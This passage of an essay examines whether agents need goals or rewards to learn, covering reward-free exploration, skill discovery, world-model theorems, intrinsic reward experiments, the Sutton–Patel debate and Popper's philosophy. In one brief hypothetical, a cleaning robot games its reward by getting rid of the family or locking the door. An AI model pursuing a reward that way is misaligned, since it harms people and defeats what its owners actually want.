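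r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

The agent doesn't know θ or μ, but what it learns about a feature in one state applies in every other state, even if there are infinitely many.

In such environments, about d²H⁵/ε² episodes are enough for all linear reward functions. An agent that knows its reward function from the start can still need d²H²/ε². So, apart from factors of H, not knowing the reward in advance doesn't increase the number of episodes needed in the worst case.

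This is partly because knowing the reward helps less. The comparison concerns the hardest environments in a broad class that includes ordinary tables of unrelated states, for which d = SA. In a table, knowing the reward still saves a factor of S, so a known goal can still help in some environments with linear structure. The agent also needs the right features before it starts, which is a strong inductive bias of the kind the no-free-lunch theorem makes unavoidable.

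### The best place to start from

An agent can also prepare for an unknown task by practicing skills. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyzes methods such as *Diversity Is All You Need*, which reward an agent for skills that an observer can tell apart by the states the agent visits. The paper represents each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a solid with flat sides and corners, and for any reward that depends only on the state, at least one of the best policies is at a corner.

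The skills these methods find are also at corners, so each one is optimal for some reward. But with S states and A actions, the methods usually find at most S different skills, while there can be as many as A^S corners. With 100 states and 2 actions, that is at most 100 skills for up to about 10³⁰ corners. Training the agent to have more skills produces duplicates, and in one three-state example the method finds only two different skills. So for many rewards, none of the skills is the best policy.

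The average of the skills is a good starting point, though, for adapting to a new reward. Eysenbach and colleagues evaluate a starting point by adding the reward still lost after adapting to the KL divergence from the starting distribution of states to the new one. The average of the skills has the lowest total when each starting point is tested on the reward that is worst for it.

To see why, suppose the robot can spend all its time in any one of the four rooms, ignoring travel. Its four skills are to stay in each room, so on average it spends a quarter of its time in each. Changing that average to "always in room 4" takes log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and the same is true for every other room. If the robot instead starts with 70 percent of its time in room 1 and 10 percent in each of the others, changing to "always in room 1" takes only 0.51 bits, but changing to "always in room 4" takes 3.32. The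 even start therefore has the smaller worst case, 2 bits instead of 3.32. But even rough knowledge of the likely goals can reduce the average. If the charger is in room 1 on 70 percent of days and in each other room on 10 percent, the uneven start takes 1.36 bits on average instead of 2.

The result unrealistically assumes that the agent can move directly from one distribution of states to another, without gathering data or working out which changes to its parameters would produce the new behavior. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this. Their theorem is therefore better used to explain why practicing skills might help than to predict that it will.

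### One representation for many rewards

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed a more ambitious method in 2021, which tries to learn the best policy for every reward before seeing any of them. It separates where a policy goes from the reward in each place. If the four-room robot goes straight from room 1 to room 4 and stops there, it enters rooms 2, 3 and 4 with discounted weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The robot can calculate these weights without knowing the rewards. If the reward is 1 in room 4, the return is 0.81. If the reward is 2 in room 2 and −1 in room 3, the return is 2 − 0.9, or 1.1.

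The difficulty is that the best policy changes with the reward, and the weights change with the policy. Touati and Ollivier therefore train a whole family of policies, each labeled by a short list of numbers z, along with two networks, F and B. The product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) approximates how much policy z will visit s′ after taking action a in state s, relative to how common s′ is in the data. When a reward function arrives, the agent calculates

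z = average of r(s)B(s) over the recorded states

and picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. It needs no further training or planning. If the approximation were exact, the policy would be optimal for any reward.

In practice z is short, so many different rewards produce the same z and therefore the same policy. If B gives rooms 2 and 3 the same list of numbers, the robot responds in the same way to a request for either room. In later tests by Touati, Jérémy Rapin and Ollivier, the method performed fairly close to agents trained separately on each reward when the recorded experience was varied enough.

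In 2025, Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues at Meta used a version of the method to control a simulated human body. They added a term to the training that kept the policies close to recorded human movements. This makes sense because a body can move in an enormous number of ways, and hardly anyone will want most of them. But it also means that the system is better prepared for rewards that can be earned through ordinary human movements than for others.

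### What a small model can leave out

A learner with limited memory has to leave things out, even with unlimited experience. Suppose the robot's model has room for either the location of the charger, which is in one of four rooms, or the positions of eight window blinds, each up or down. Every night, someone moves the charger and resets the blinds at random. Remembering the charger reduces prediction loss by 2 bits each time the robot looks around again, while remembering the blinds reduces it by 8. A predictor that minimizes its total loss will therefore remember the blinds, while one that learns to predict reward will remember the charger. The robot's designers could instead give the charger more weight in the prediction loss, but they would be choosing that weight with a goal in mind.

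MuZero is a successful example of learning only what matters for reward. Its model predicts rewards, returns and MuZero's moves instead of what the screen will show. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that planned with the actual rules.

In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a general account of such models, which they call value equivalence. In simplified form, a model P̃ is equivalent to the real environment P for a set of value functions v if

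Σ P̃(s′ | s, a)v(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

for every state, action and v in the set, and it predicts the same rewards. Suppose a move leads to rooms A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only room A has any value. A model that gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is wrong about B and C, but an agent planning with it loses nothing. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* makes the broader point that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

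If the agent may also have to value room B on its own, the model needs the right probability for B as well, and then the probability for C must be right too. With 100 possible next states, one value function determines only one number, but 99 sufficiently different ones determine the whole distribution. As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models are good enough, until only the accurate one is left. The elevator problem was hard for the same reason, since a robot that has to be ready for any reward needs all 100 probabilities for each button instead of the single number it would need for one reward.

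### Does an agent with many goals need an accurate model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, someone can recover an accurate model of its environment by observing only how it responds to different goals.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change. The agent's policy has no randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking an action there, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the recovered one, then

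|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that moving forward from room 2 succeeds with a probability of 0.95. An observer asks the robot to make 20 attempts and succeed either at least 19 times or at most 18 times. The robot first presses one of two buttons to show which it is aiming for. A robot that chooses perfectly picks "at least 19", which has a 74 percent chance. If the choice is between all 20 and at most 19, it picks "at most 19", which has a 64 percent chance. From the point where the robot switches, the observer can estimate the probability as 19/20, or 0.95, without looking inside the robot.

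For this transition, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 must have a model that is accurate to within about 0.03. With n = 10,001, the limit is about 0.003. But for a rare transition with a probability of 0.001, the error at n = 101 can be almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

An agent that optimizes only for its next step doesn't need a model. If moving forward is a robot's best way to enter room 3 on its next step, it should move forward whether that works 95 percent of the time or 40 percent, so its choice doesn't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough model from such an agent's policy.

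They also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't observe their whole environment, and to agents with a narrower range of goals.

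This supports one version of the claim that knowledge is independent of goals. Two agents that are each competent at all these goals must contain nearly the same model, whatever they are currently doing. However, the theorem doesn't show that an agent can acquire the model without goals, since it assumes an agent that is already good at achieving them. Richens and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The proof depends on goals such as "succeed at most 18 times out of 20", which test one transition at a time and hardly anyone would want, so an agent could be excellent at every task people care about and still be wrong about much of its environment.

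The list of states also comes from outside the theorem. If the list omits the daylight on the floor, an agent can satisfy every assumption and know nothing about daylight. Blackwell's order has the same limitation.

The theorem also strengthens the argument from limited memory. If competence at all these goals requires an accurate model, then an agent whose model is too small to be accurate must do badly at some of them. It can choose which ones only if it or its designers know which goals matter less.

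## Do intrinsic rewards serve an external goal after all?

Evolution may have made animals enjoy acquiring the information most likely to matter. If so, curiosity is less independent of goals than it looks when we study a single animal or robot, because reproductive success determined which kinds of curiosity survived.

### Choosing a reward by its results

In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. They distinguish an agent's reward from its fitness, which is a score for its whole life, such as the number of its offspring. Given a type of agent, a set R of possible reward functions and a range of environments, the optimal reward function is

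r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life lived with reward function r, and F(h) is its fitness. E averages over the random choice of environment and chance events during the life.

Suppose a company makes robots for many four-room buildings, where the charger's room varies from building to building, and measures fitness by charges per week. Some robots get a reward of 1 for each charge. Others also get 0.1 for entering a room they haven't visited that day. If the first group averages six charges a week and the second averages nine, the second reward function is better, even though entering a room doesn't itself add to fitness.

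The optimal reward function can't do worse than one that copies fitness, because R includes both. Singh and colleagues ran two experiments to see when another reward function would do better than the copy.

### An animal that plays with empty boxes

In the first experiment, a simulated animal lived on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of its four corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box had a 10 percent chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. The animal used Q-learning, and Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions based on its hunger and the state of the boxes.

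In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The table gives the best reward function for each version.

| Situation | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
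| Hungry, just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both reward functions favor opening a box, although this doesn't count toward fitness. In the second version, the reward for opening a box is still negative, but it is 0.04 higher than the reward for anything else a hungry animal can do. The animal therefore played with the boxes while they were empty and learned the way to them, so it was ready when food appeared.

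In both versions, the best reward function led to more meals than the best one that rewarded only eating. An animal with the eating-only reward tended to stay near one box and wait for it to close, while an animal with the best reward function ran back and forth between the two boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Some reward functions rewarded play too much, so the animal kept both boxes open more often but had too little time to eat.

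This animal learned from reward the whole time, but to an observer it would look like one of Blodgett's rats, because it explored without food and then performed well once food arrived. The simulation shows how an internal reward could produce the same behavior, though it doesn't show that rats learn this way.

### A bird that can't see the worm

In the second experiment, a simulated bird lived on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm was at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only when on the same square. After the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps.

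The bird learned a world model by counting where its moves led, and always followed the plan that looked best. Its reward was

r = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is an intrinsic reward for doing something it hasn't done recently. It is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.99 for one last taken 100 steps ago.

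| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The eating-only bird nearly starved because its model didn't track where the bird had already looked. The model kept predicting food where the bird had found it before, the one place the next worm can't be. It also predicted that untried actions would have no effect, so the bird had no reason to try them.

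With the best weights, the agent gets about 0.48 (0.989 × 0.49) more reward for choosing the action it last took 100 steps ago than for choosing the one it last took two steps ago. This difference is more than three times the reward for eating a worm, although only eating worms counts toward fitness.

The contrast between 409 worms and one is somewhat misleading, because most reinforcement learners make at least some random moves and this bird made almost none. The random bird is a fairer comparison, and the best reward function still led to almost seven times as many worms. Singh and colleagues also wrote the novelty term themselves, so the search only had to find its weight. The experiment with the boxes is better evidence that selection can produce a reward for play, because its search started only with hunger and the state of the boxes.

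Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic reward is to compensate for an agent's limitations. The bird needed a reward for novelty because it had a poor memory and a poor model. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who similarly argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by maximizing its expected number of descendants. Real animals lack this understanding, so they benefit from valuing eating and sex for their own sake.

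This reasoning underlies Barto's continuum between extrinsic and intrinsic reward. The same selection process produces rewards for eating and for play, and they differ only in how directly each leads to reproduction. Even sex does not always lead to offspring, so by a strict standard all of an animal's rewards are intrinsic.

### Does a curious animal aim at survival?

The reason a motive exists can be different from what the motive aims at. A father might give his daughter puzzles so that she will become good at math, while she does them because they are fun. Similarly, even if curiosity exists because it helps animals survive and reproduce, a curious animal need not be pursuing those goals.

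We can tell the two apart when they conflict. If food never arrived in the boxes, the simulated animal would still open them, because its reward function would be the same. Real animals behave similarly. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which rats crossed electrified grids to explore new places, and monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window.

Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, reject the idea that these animals were curious only because they had learned that exploring leads to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned this. Singh and colleagues add that a learned reward loses its effect unless it keeps leading to the original reward, whereas the opportunity to explore stays rewarding by itself.

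So an animal can be curious without having survival as a goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* makes the same point about reproduction, which may result from an animal's motives without being represented anywhere in its brain. Curiosity isn't evidence that an animal wants to survive, though some animals may want to, and people clearly do.

The external goal still affects what the animal learns. Evolution made some things more interesting than others, so a curious animal tends to learn the kind of thing that helped its ancestors. But an agent can also learn from a reward function that doesn't serve an external goal. The animals that kept the boxes open and neglected to eat had learned something too, though what they learned was bad for their fitness.

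### Who selects an artificial agent's curiosity?

For artificial agents, designers take the place of evolution. They try several intrinsic rewards, compare the agents' scores on a benchmark and keep the rewards that work. In the formula for r*, R is the set of candidate rewards, F is the benchmark score and the range of environments is the set used for testing.

Keller and colleagues ranked 24 exploration methods using tasks such as walking and making tools. If a company adopts the winning method, those tasks will have influenced how its robot explores, even though the robot has never been trained on them.

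This influence can convey little information. Choosing one of 24 methods conveys at most log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, about the tasks, and choosing one of 54,000 reward functions at most 15.7 bits. A world model can contain far more than that, so most of its contents must come from experience. However, earlier benchmarks probably influenced which methods the researchers thought of trying, and a few bits can greatly change where an agent goes.

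A designer could also choose a reward without reference to a task, for example by testing whether it leads to better exploration in Viteri and colleagues' sense. The designer would still have the purpose of building an agent that learns a lot, but that purpose wouldn't favor one use of the knowledge over another except where the criterion leaves a choice open.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues consider this good advice for people writing rewards by hand, but their experiments show that a reward containing hints about how to succeed can work better. However, they found their best reward functions through an extensive search, and a designer who guesses might create a simulated animal that opens boxes but doesn't eat.

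### Is reward enough for intelligence?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes something much broader, that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximize reward. A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and stop other squirrels from stealing them, but it doesn't need a separate goal for each of these abilities.

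The reward-is-enough thesis concerns the abilities an agent develops while pursuing one reward, whereas the reward hypothesis holds that reward can express any goal.

They argue that no agent has the capacity to start with all the knowledge it might need. A child born in the Arctic may need to know about ice and polar bears, while one born in Africa may need to know about savannah and lions. Many other possible events would call for other knowledge. To get a lot of reward, an agent must therefore learn what its own circumstances require. Some knowledge still has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has time to learn.

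Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward doesn't matter much. For example, an agent that received a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help. If nearly any reward leads to similar general abilities, then their position is closer to the universal-learner hypothesis than their paper's title suggests, though the learner still needs some reward.

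TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis so vague it is almost meaningless, and says it rests on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. That is a bit harsh, since Silver and colleagues cite successes such as AlphaZero, which learned many aspects of Go from a reward for winning. But much of their argument is nearly true by definition. If an environment gives high reward only to agents with certain knowledge, an agent with high reward has that knowledge. Lecture slides from McGill University call their paper a thought experiment, which seems fair.

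The argument doesn't show that an agent will acquire the knowledge, because a reward can make knowledge useful without giving a particular learner any way to get it. The bird's environment required it to search all three corridors, but when it was rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm in its whole life.

Silver and colleagues accept part of this. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they allow its internal reward to differ from the goal it serves. They also say an agent can learn to predict its observations if this helps it gain reward later. These replies make the thesis more plausible but weaker as a claim about learning, because an agent could learn nearly everything it knows from prediction and curiosity and still count as an example of reward being enough.

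The thesis is also that reward is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Silver and colleagues do argue that prediction alone can't be enough for "goal-oriented intelligence", because it doesn't determine which action an agent should choose. This is right, but it doesn't settle whether a predictor can learn. They come closer to saying that reward is necessary when they write that learning from long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. That may be true of learning to pursue a goal, but a language model gets its feedback from the next token.

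*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) objects to the example of a kitchen robot that learns many abilities by maximizing cleanliness. The robot might instead get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. This objection is mainly that the reward misstates what people want, not that the robot would learn little, since getting rid of a family also takes a lot of knowledge. But the reward may also fail to encourage learning, because a robot that can keep the kitchen clean by locking the door doesn't need to learn what the utensils are.

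### Can one number hold several goals?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to representing reward as a single number. People and animals have many conflicting aims, and the researchers argue that adding these together with fixed weights excludes some reasonable compromises.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels and patrols a building, and it can follow three policies:

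| Policy | Parcels per day | Patrols per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

An owner who wants some of both every day might prefer C. But if the reward is w for each parcel and 1 − w for each patrol, no value of w makes C the best policy, because C always scores 4 and the better of A and B scores at least 5.

This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against all single-number rewards. The owner could give the robot a reward at the end of the day equal to the smaller of its two totals. C would then earn 4 and the others nothing. Absolute priorities are a harder case. If the owner would never accept even the slightest additional risk of injury for any number of parcels, no ordinary numerical scale can represent that preference.

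Vamplew and colleagues agree that an agent can acquire knowledge and learn to imitate with a single reward. Their main point about learning is that a single reward makes it harder to adapt when priorities change. A robot that only sees a total reward of 3 can't tell how much came from parcels and how much from patrols, so it has to relearn if the owner stops caring about parcels. A robot that sees the two amounts separately can prepare for such a change. This is a real advantage, but a robot with a good world model would already have much of it, because it could predict parcels and patrols without a reward for either.

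### Tasks that no simple reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state can't express some tasks. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The owner wants it always to use different colors in the two rooms, but doesn't care which color goes where. A reward of 1 for red in room 1 and 1 for blue in room 2 gives these totals for one visit to each room:

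| Button in room 1 | Button in room 2 | Acceptable? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | 2 |
| Blue | Red | Yes | 0 |
| Red | Red | No | 1 |
| Blue | Blue | No | 1 |

Choosing different reward numbers doesn't help. The two acceptable policies together use each button once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs always have the same total reward. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more reward than both unacceptable ones.

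The problem disappears if the robot's state includes the last button it pressed, because the reward can then depend on whether the color changed. Whether a reward can express a task can therefore depend on what the state includes. Abel and colleagues also found that many randomly generated tasks in small environments had no suitable reward, so the problem isn't limited to a few contrived cases.

They distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task. They explicitly limit their theorems to the first use. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, fitness defined the task and the rewards for play and novelty were the bread crumbs.

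### When is a goal equivalent to a reward?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals reward can express, under some assumptions about what a goal is. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

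- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B is between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

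The value of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

The owner's preferences about the buttons violate the last condition, under which a first step can weaken a preference about what comes next or leave it unchanged, but can't reverse it. The owner prefers blue after red and red after blue.

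A limit on average energy use can make preferences violate independence. Suppose a robot must use no more than 10 units a day on average. Plan A uses 10 units and delivers 5 parcels, while plan B uses 12 and delivers 8, so the owner has to prefer A. If the robot rests on a random half of the days and follows the plan on the others, both plans stay within the limit, and the owner prefers B because it delivers more.

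Bowling and colleagues have a good case that many goals are equivalent to rewards, but a system with such a goal need not have learned from reward. A planner could receive the goal after training, and someone else could calculate the equivalent reward later. Similarly, a statistician can describe the four-room robot's tally as minimizing a loss that the program never calculates.

The theorem applies even to a system that is indifferent between all histories. Its preferences meet all five conditions, and a reward of zero at every step represents them. The afternoon-log predictor could be indifferent in this way and still correctly predict where every door leads.

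## Does learning mean anything without a goal?

Richard Sutton wouldn't call a system intelligent if it were indifferent between all outcomes, however well it predicted them. He explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that was mostly about language models. His argument applies beyond language models, because it seems to imply that a system needs a goal to be right about anything.

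### Sutton's argument

In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton takes this definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research.
2. An action is right or wrong, or better or worse than another, only in relation to a goal.
3. Predicting the next token isn't a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence which token arrives.
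4. A system that only predicts text therefore has no right thing to say.
5. Knowledge has to be about something that could turn out to be true. With no right thing to say, the system has no knowledge, so it can't give later learning a good starting point.

The third step fits the distinction between a training objective and a goal. The move from the fourth step to the fifth is weaker, because "right" changes meaning. The right thing to say is the best action, which depends on a goal, but a prediction can also be right in the sense of being true.

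Sutton accepts much of this in the same interview. He says an agent's model of the world is "not learned from reward". The agent builds it by acting and seeing what happens. Predictions about the world have a ground truth, because one can wait and see whether they come true. He lists prediction alongside trial and error as one of the basic ways animals learn. He also calls the choice of reward arbitrary and thinks part of the reward should depend on how much the agent's understanding is growing. But to reward growing understanding, a designer needs a way to measure it that doesn't already depend on the reward.

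By these standards, the four-room predictor can be right or wrong even though it has no goal. Sutton can exclude language models only because he also claims that text isn't a record of what happens. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen.

This is a real limitation, but the model's predictions can still be right or wrong, because what someone wrote next is a fact. If the text is a weather station's log, predicting the next token can mean predicting the next temperature.

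Sutton's other complaint is that nothing surprises a language model in use. If a user gives an unexpected reply, the model's parameters stay the same. Patel answered that a model can say what reply it expects, and can notice partway through a math problem that its approach is failing. Neither satisfied Sutton, who wants a lasting change. But whether a system is still learning is a separate matter from whether it has a goal, as these examples show:

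| | Still learning in use | Parameters fixed before use |
|---|---|---|
| Has a goal | A robot that keeps updating its plans for reaching the charger | A chess program that plays to win but never changes |
| Has no goal | A tally that keeps counting where each move leads | The predictor trained on the afternoon's log |

The tally in the bottom left corrects itself after every unexpected outcome for as long as it runs. It has no goal, but it meets Sutton's demand for continual learning.

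### Is prediction just a short game?

A few days later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel argued that Sutton's categories overlap. He wrote that imitating text is reinforcement learning with an episode one token long. The model guesses the next token and receives a reward based on how well it predicted.

The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a network picks a token according to its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the token matches the text. If the correct token has probability p, the expected reward is p. Ordinary training raises log p instead. Any change that raises one raises the other, but the slope of the natural logarithm is 1/p, so at p = 0.01 the gradient in ordinary training is 100 times as large.

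The two are closely related, though one is far more efficient. But if a prediction score counts as reward, then so does nearly any training objective, and "learning needs reward" becomes true by definition. Sutton is unlikely to accept that definition, because it implies that language models have the reward he says they lack.

Patel argues, more practically, that training on human text makes later learning from reward possible. Developers have used reward to train models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he says they couldn't have done this from scratch. He thinks it hardly matters whether we call the starting point a model of the world or a model of people, as long as it helps. Sutton had already said that mathematics is a special case. A system can have the goal of finding a proof, and it can calculate the consequences of each step, whereas it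 has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel said that children imitate, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's point that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic. Sutton accepted that example but called imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction. For example, an infant can hear a word, but nobody can show her which muscles to move to say it.

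Other critics of the interview objected to the definition of intelligence. Bacteria seek food and avoid hazards, but few people would call them intelligent, so having goals isn't enough. The goals also don't have to be one's own, since an intelligent servant could spend all day achieving someone else's. The servant example is more useful here because McCarthy's definition requires an *ability* to achieve goals, and a good world model provides much of that ability before anyone specifies a goal.

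### What keeps knowledge correct?

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he still calls having a goal a central part of the mind and says that all learning is continual. But he also calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and says the fluent use of language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He complains that their training happens only once, but he describes it as generating and structuring new concepts, so it is hard to maintain that they never learned anything.

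In that conversation, Javed asks what keeps a system's knowledge correct. He says that people check a language model's answers during later training and then freeze its parameters. A mind that keeps changing has to stay coherent some other way. Javed suggests that an agent might prefer a new way of looking at things because it generalizes or predicts better, and neither standard is defined in terms of reward.

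Sutton also wants systems to keep producing new possibilities. An ordinary network starts with random parameters and gradually loses this variety as it trains. An algorithm that he and his colleagues call continual backpropagation keeps adding units with new random parameters, and ordinary training then tests whether they are useful. The Decoder reports a 2026 talk in which he called for AI that manages variation, evaluation and selective retention by itself. He objected to generating ideas without evaluating them, and counted Claude Code, a programming tool that can test what it writes, among the systems that have found things both new and good.

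Evaluation requires a standard, but reward is only one possible standard. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a similar account of how knowledge grows, starting from problems.

### Popper's bucket and searchlight

Popper once began a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to observe carefully and write down what they observed. In his account, which Quotewise reproduces, they asked what he wanted them to observe. He concluded that the instruction was absurd because observation needs "a chosen object, a definite task, an interest, a point of view, a problem".

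Popper attacked what he called the bucket theory of the mind, which holds that experience pours in through the senses and collects as knowledge. On his own theory, the mind is more like a searchlight. *Searching for the Searchlight Theory* describes three stages: a person forms a problem or an expectation, tries out solutions and discards the false ones. *Summary of Popper’s lectures at the LSE* adds a fourth stage, new problems, from which the process can start again.

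The afternoon's log is a good example of selection. It records rooms and moves but not the daylight or the sound of the wheels, because its designer was interested in navigation. That interest shaped the data the predictor learned from, even though the predictor itself had no navigation goal.

*Methods of Science*, a set of NPTEL lecture notes, rejects the objection that problems come from observations in the first place. If two people see a door open, only the one who expected it to be locked has something to explain. Her expectation may have come from earlier observations, but those needed expectations too, so the chain has to begin with something she didn't learn. Popper thought it began with inborn dispositions. This is close to the conclusion that every learner needs an inductive bias, and an inductive bias isn't a goal.

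On Popper's list, a definite task is much like a goal, but a point of view or an expectation need not be. Suppose the predictor gives room 3 a probability of 0.9, but the log shows that the robot stayed in room 2. The failed expectation is a problem, and training eliminates a mistake by reducing the error, though only in a minimal sense. The predictor doesn't have to want anything for this to happen.

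It can't reach Popper's fourth stage. Its designers gave it one problem, predicting what comes next, and it can't move on to a new one, such as why the robot slips at that particular door. A curious agent can at least go back to the door, though its reward then partly determines which problem it works on.

### Can reward produce a new idea?

The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, thinks new knowledge comes from creative guesses and creative criticism. Deutsch (2019) applies this to how people work out the purpose of someone else's action. He argues that Bayesian updating isn't enough because it can adjust or choose among existing guesses but can't produce a new one.

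Suppose a caretaker touches a radiator every morning. An observer thinks he is equally likely to be warming his hands or checking for leaks. Then he touches it on a hot day. The probability that he would do this is 0.1 if he is warming his hands and 0.9 if he is checking for leaks, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the leak theory rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But if he is really feeling for a spare key behind the radiator, updating the probabilities of these two theories will never produce that idea. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem by considering every computable hypothesis from the start, but nobody can build it.

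Reward has a similar limitation, because it can make a robot repeat a move only after the robot has tried it. In "Creative blocks", an essay in *Aeon Magazine*, Deutsch complains that computer scientists still hope to build human-like thought on "essentially behaviourist lines". Behaviorists explained learning largely by reward and punishment, and Deutsch points out that most psychologists have abandoned behaviorism.

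However, criticism doesn't produce ideas either. Deutsch's theory needs a source of guesses, and a program can also generate them, at random if necessary, and use reward to eliminate the bad ones. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, from a reward for the result. Sutton, who plays chess, admires how patiently AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position. Deutsch could answer that finding a strategy in a game with known rules isn't the same as explaining something. He also argues that evolutionary selection can't be a shortcut to a thinking machine, because someone would first have to automate the test for thinking.

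A criticism can also contain more information than a reward. If the robot's plan for reaching the charger fails, a reward of 0 shows only that something went wrong, while finding that door 3 is locked shows which part of the plan to replace. This doesn't make reward useless, but it is a reason to separate Deutsch's claim that learning needs problems from the claim that it needs reward. Someone can consistently accept the first and deny the second.

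### Do we believe things because we want the truth?

Philosophers have a related dispute about what makes a belief rational. On the instrumental view, following the evidence is rational because it serves a goal, usually that of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. W. V. Quine treated the study of good reasoning as a branch of engineering, a technology for seeking truth. If this view is right, a believer with no goals is neither rational nor irrational.

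Thomas Kelly criticized the instrumental view in 2003. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, sets out his argument and the replies to it. Kelly has no wish to know whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child, or whether a certain street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way. He would prefer not to know how a film he hasn't seen ends. Yet if he comes across strong evidence about any of these, he has a reason to believe what it supports, so the reason doesn't seem to depend on his goals.

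Instrumentalists could say that Kelly wants the truth in each case but wants something else more. That may explain the film, but it is hard to see what he would want more than the truth about Humphrey's family. They could also say that trivial truths help people find important ones. This is often true, but Kelly insists that correct beliefs about such things would serve none of his goals.

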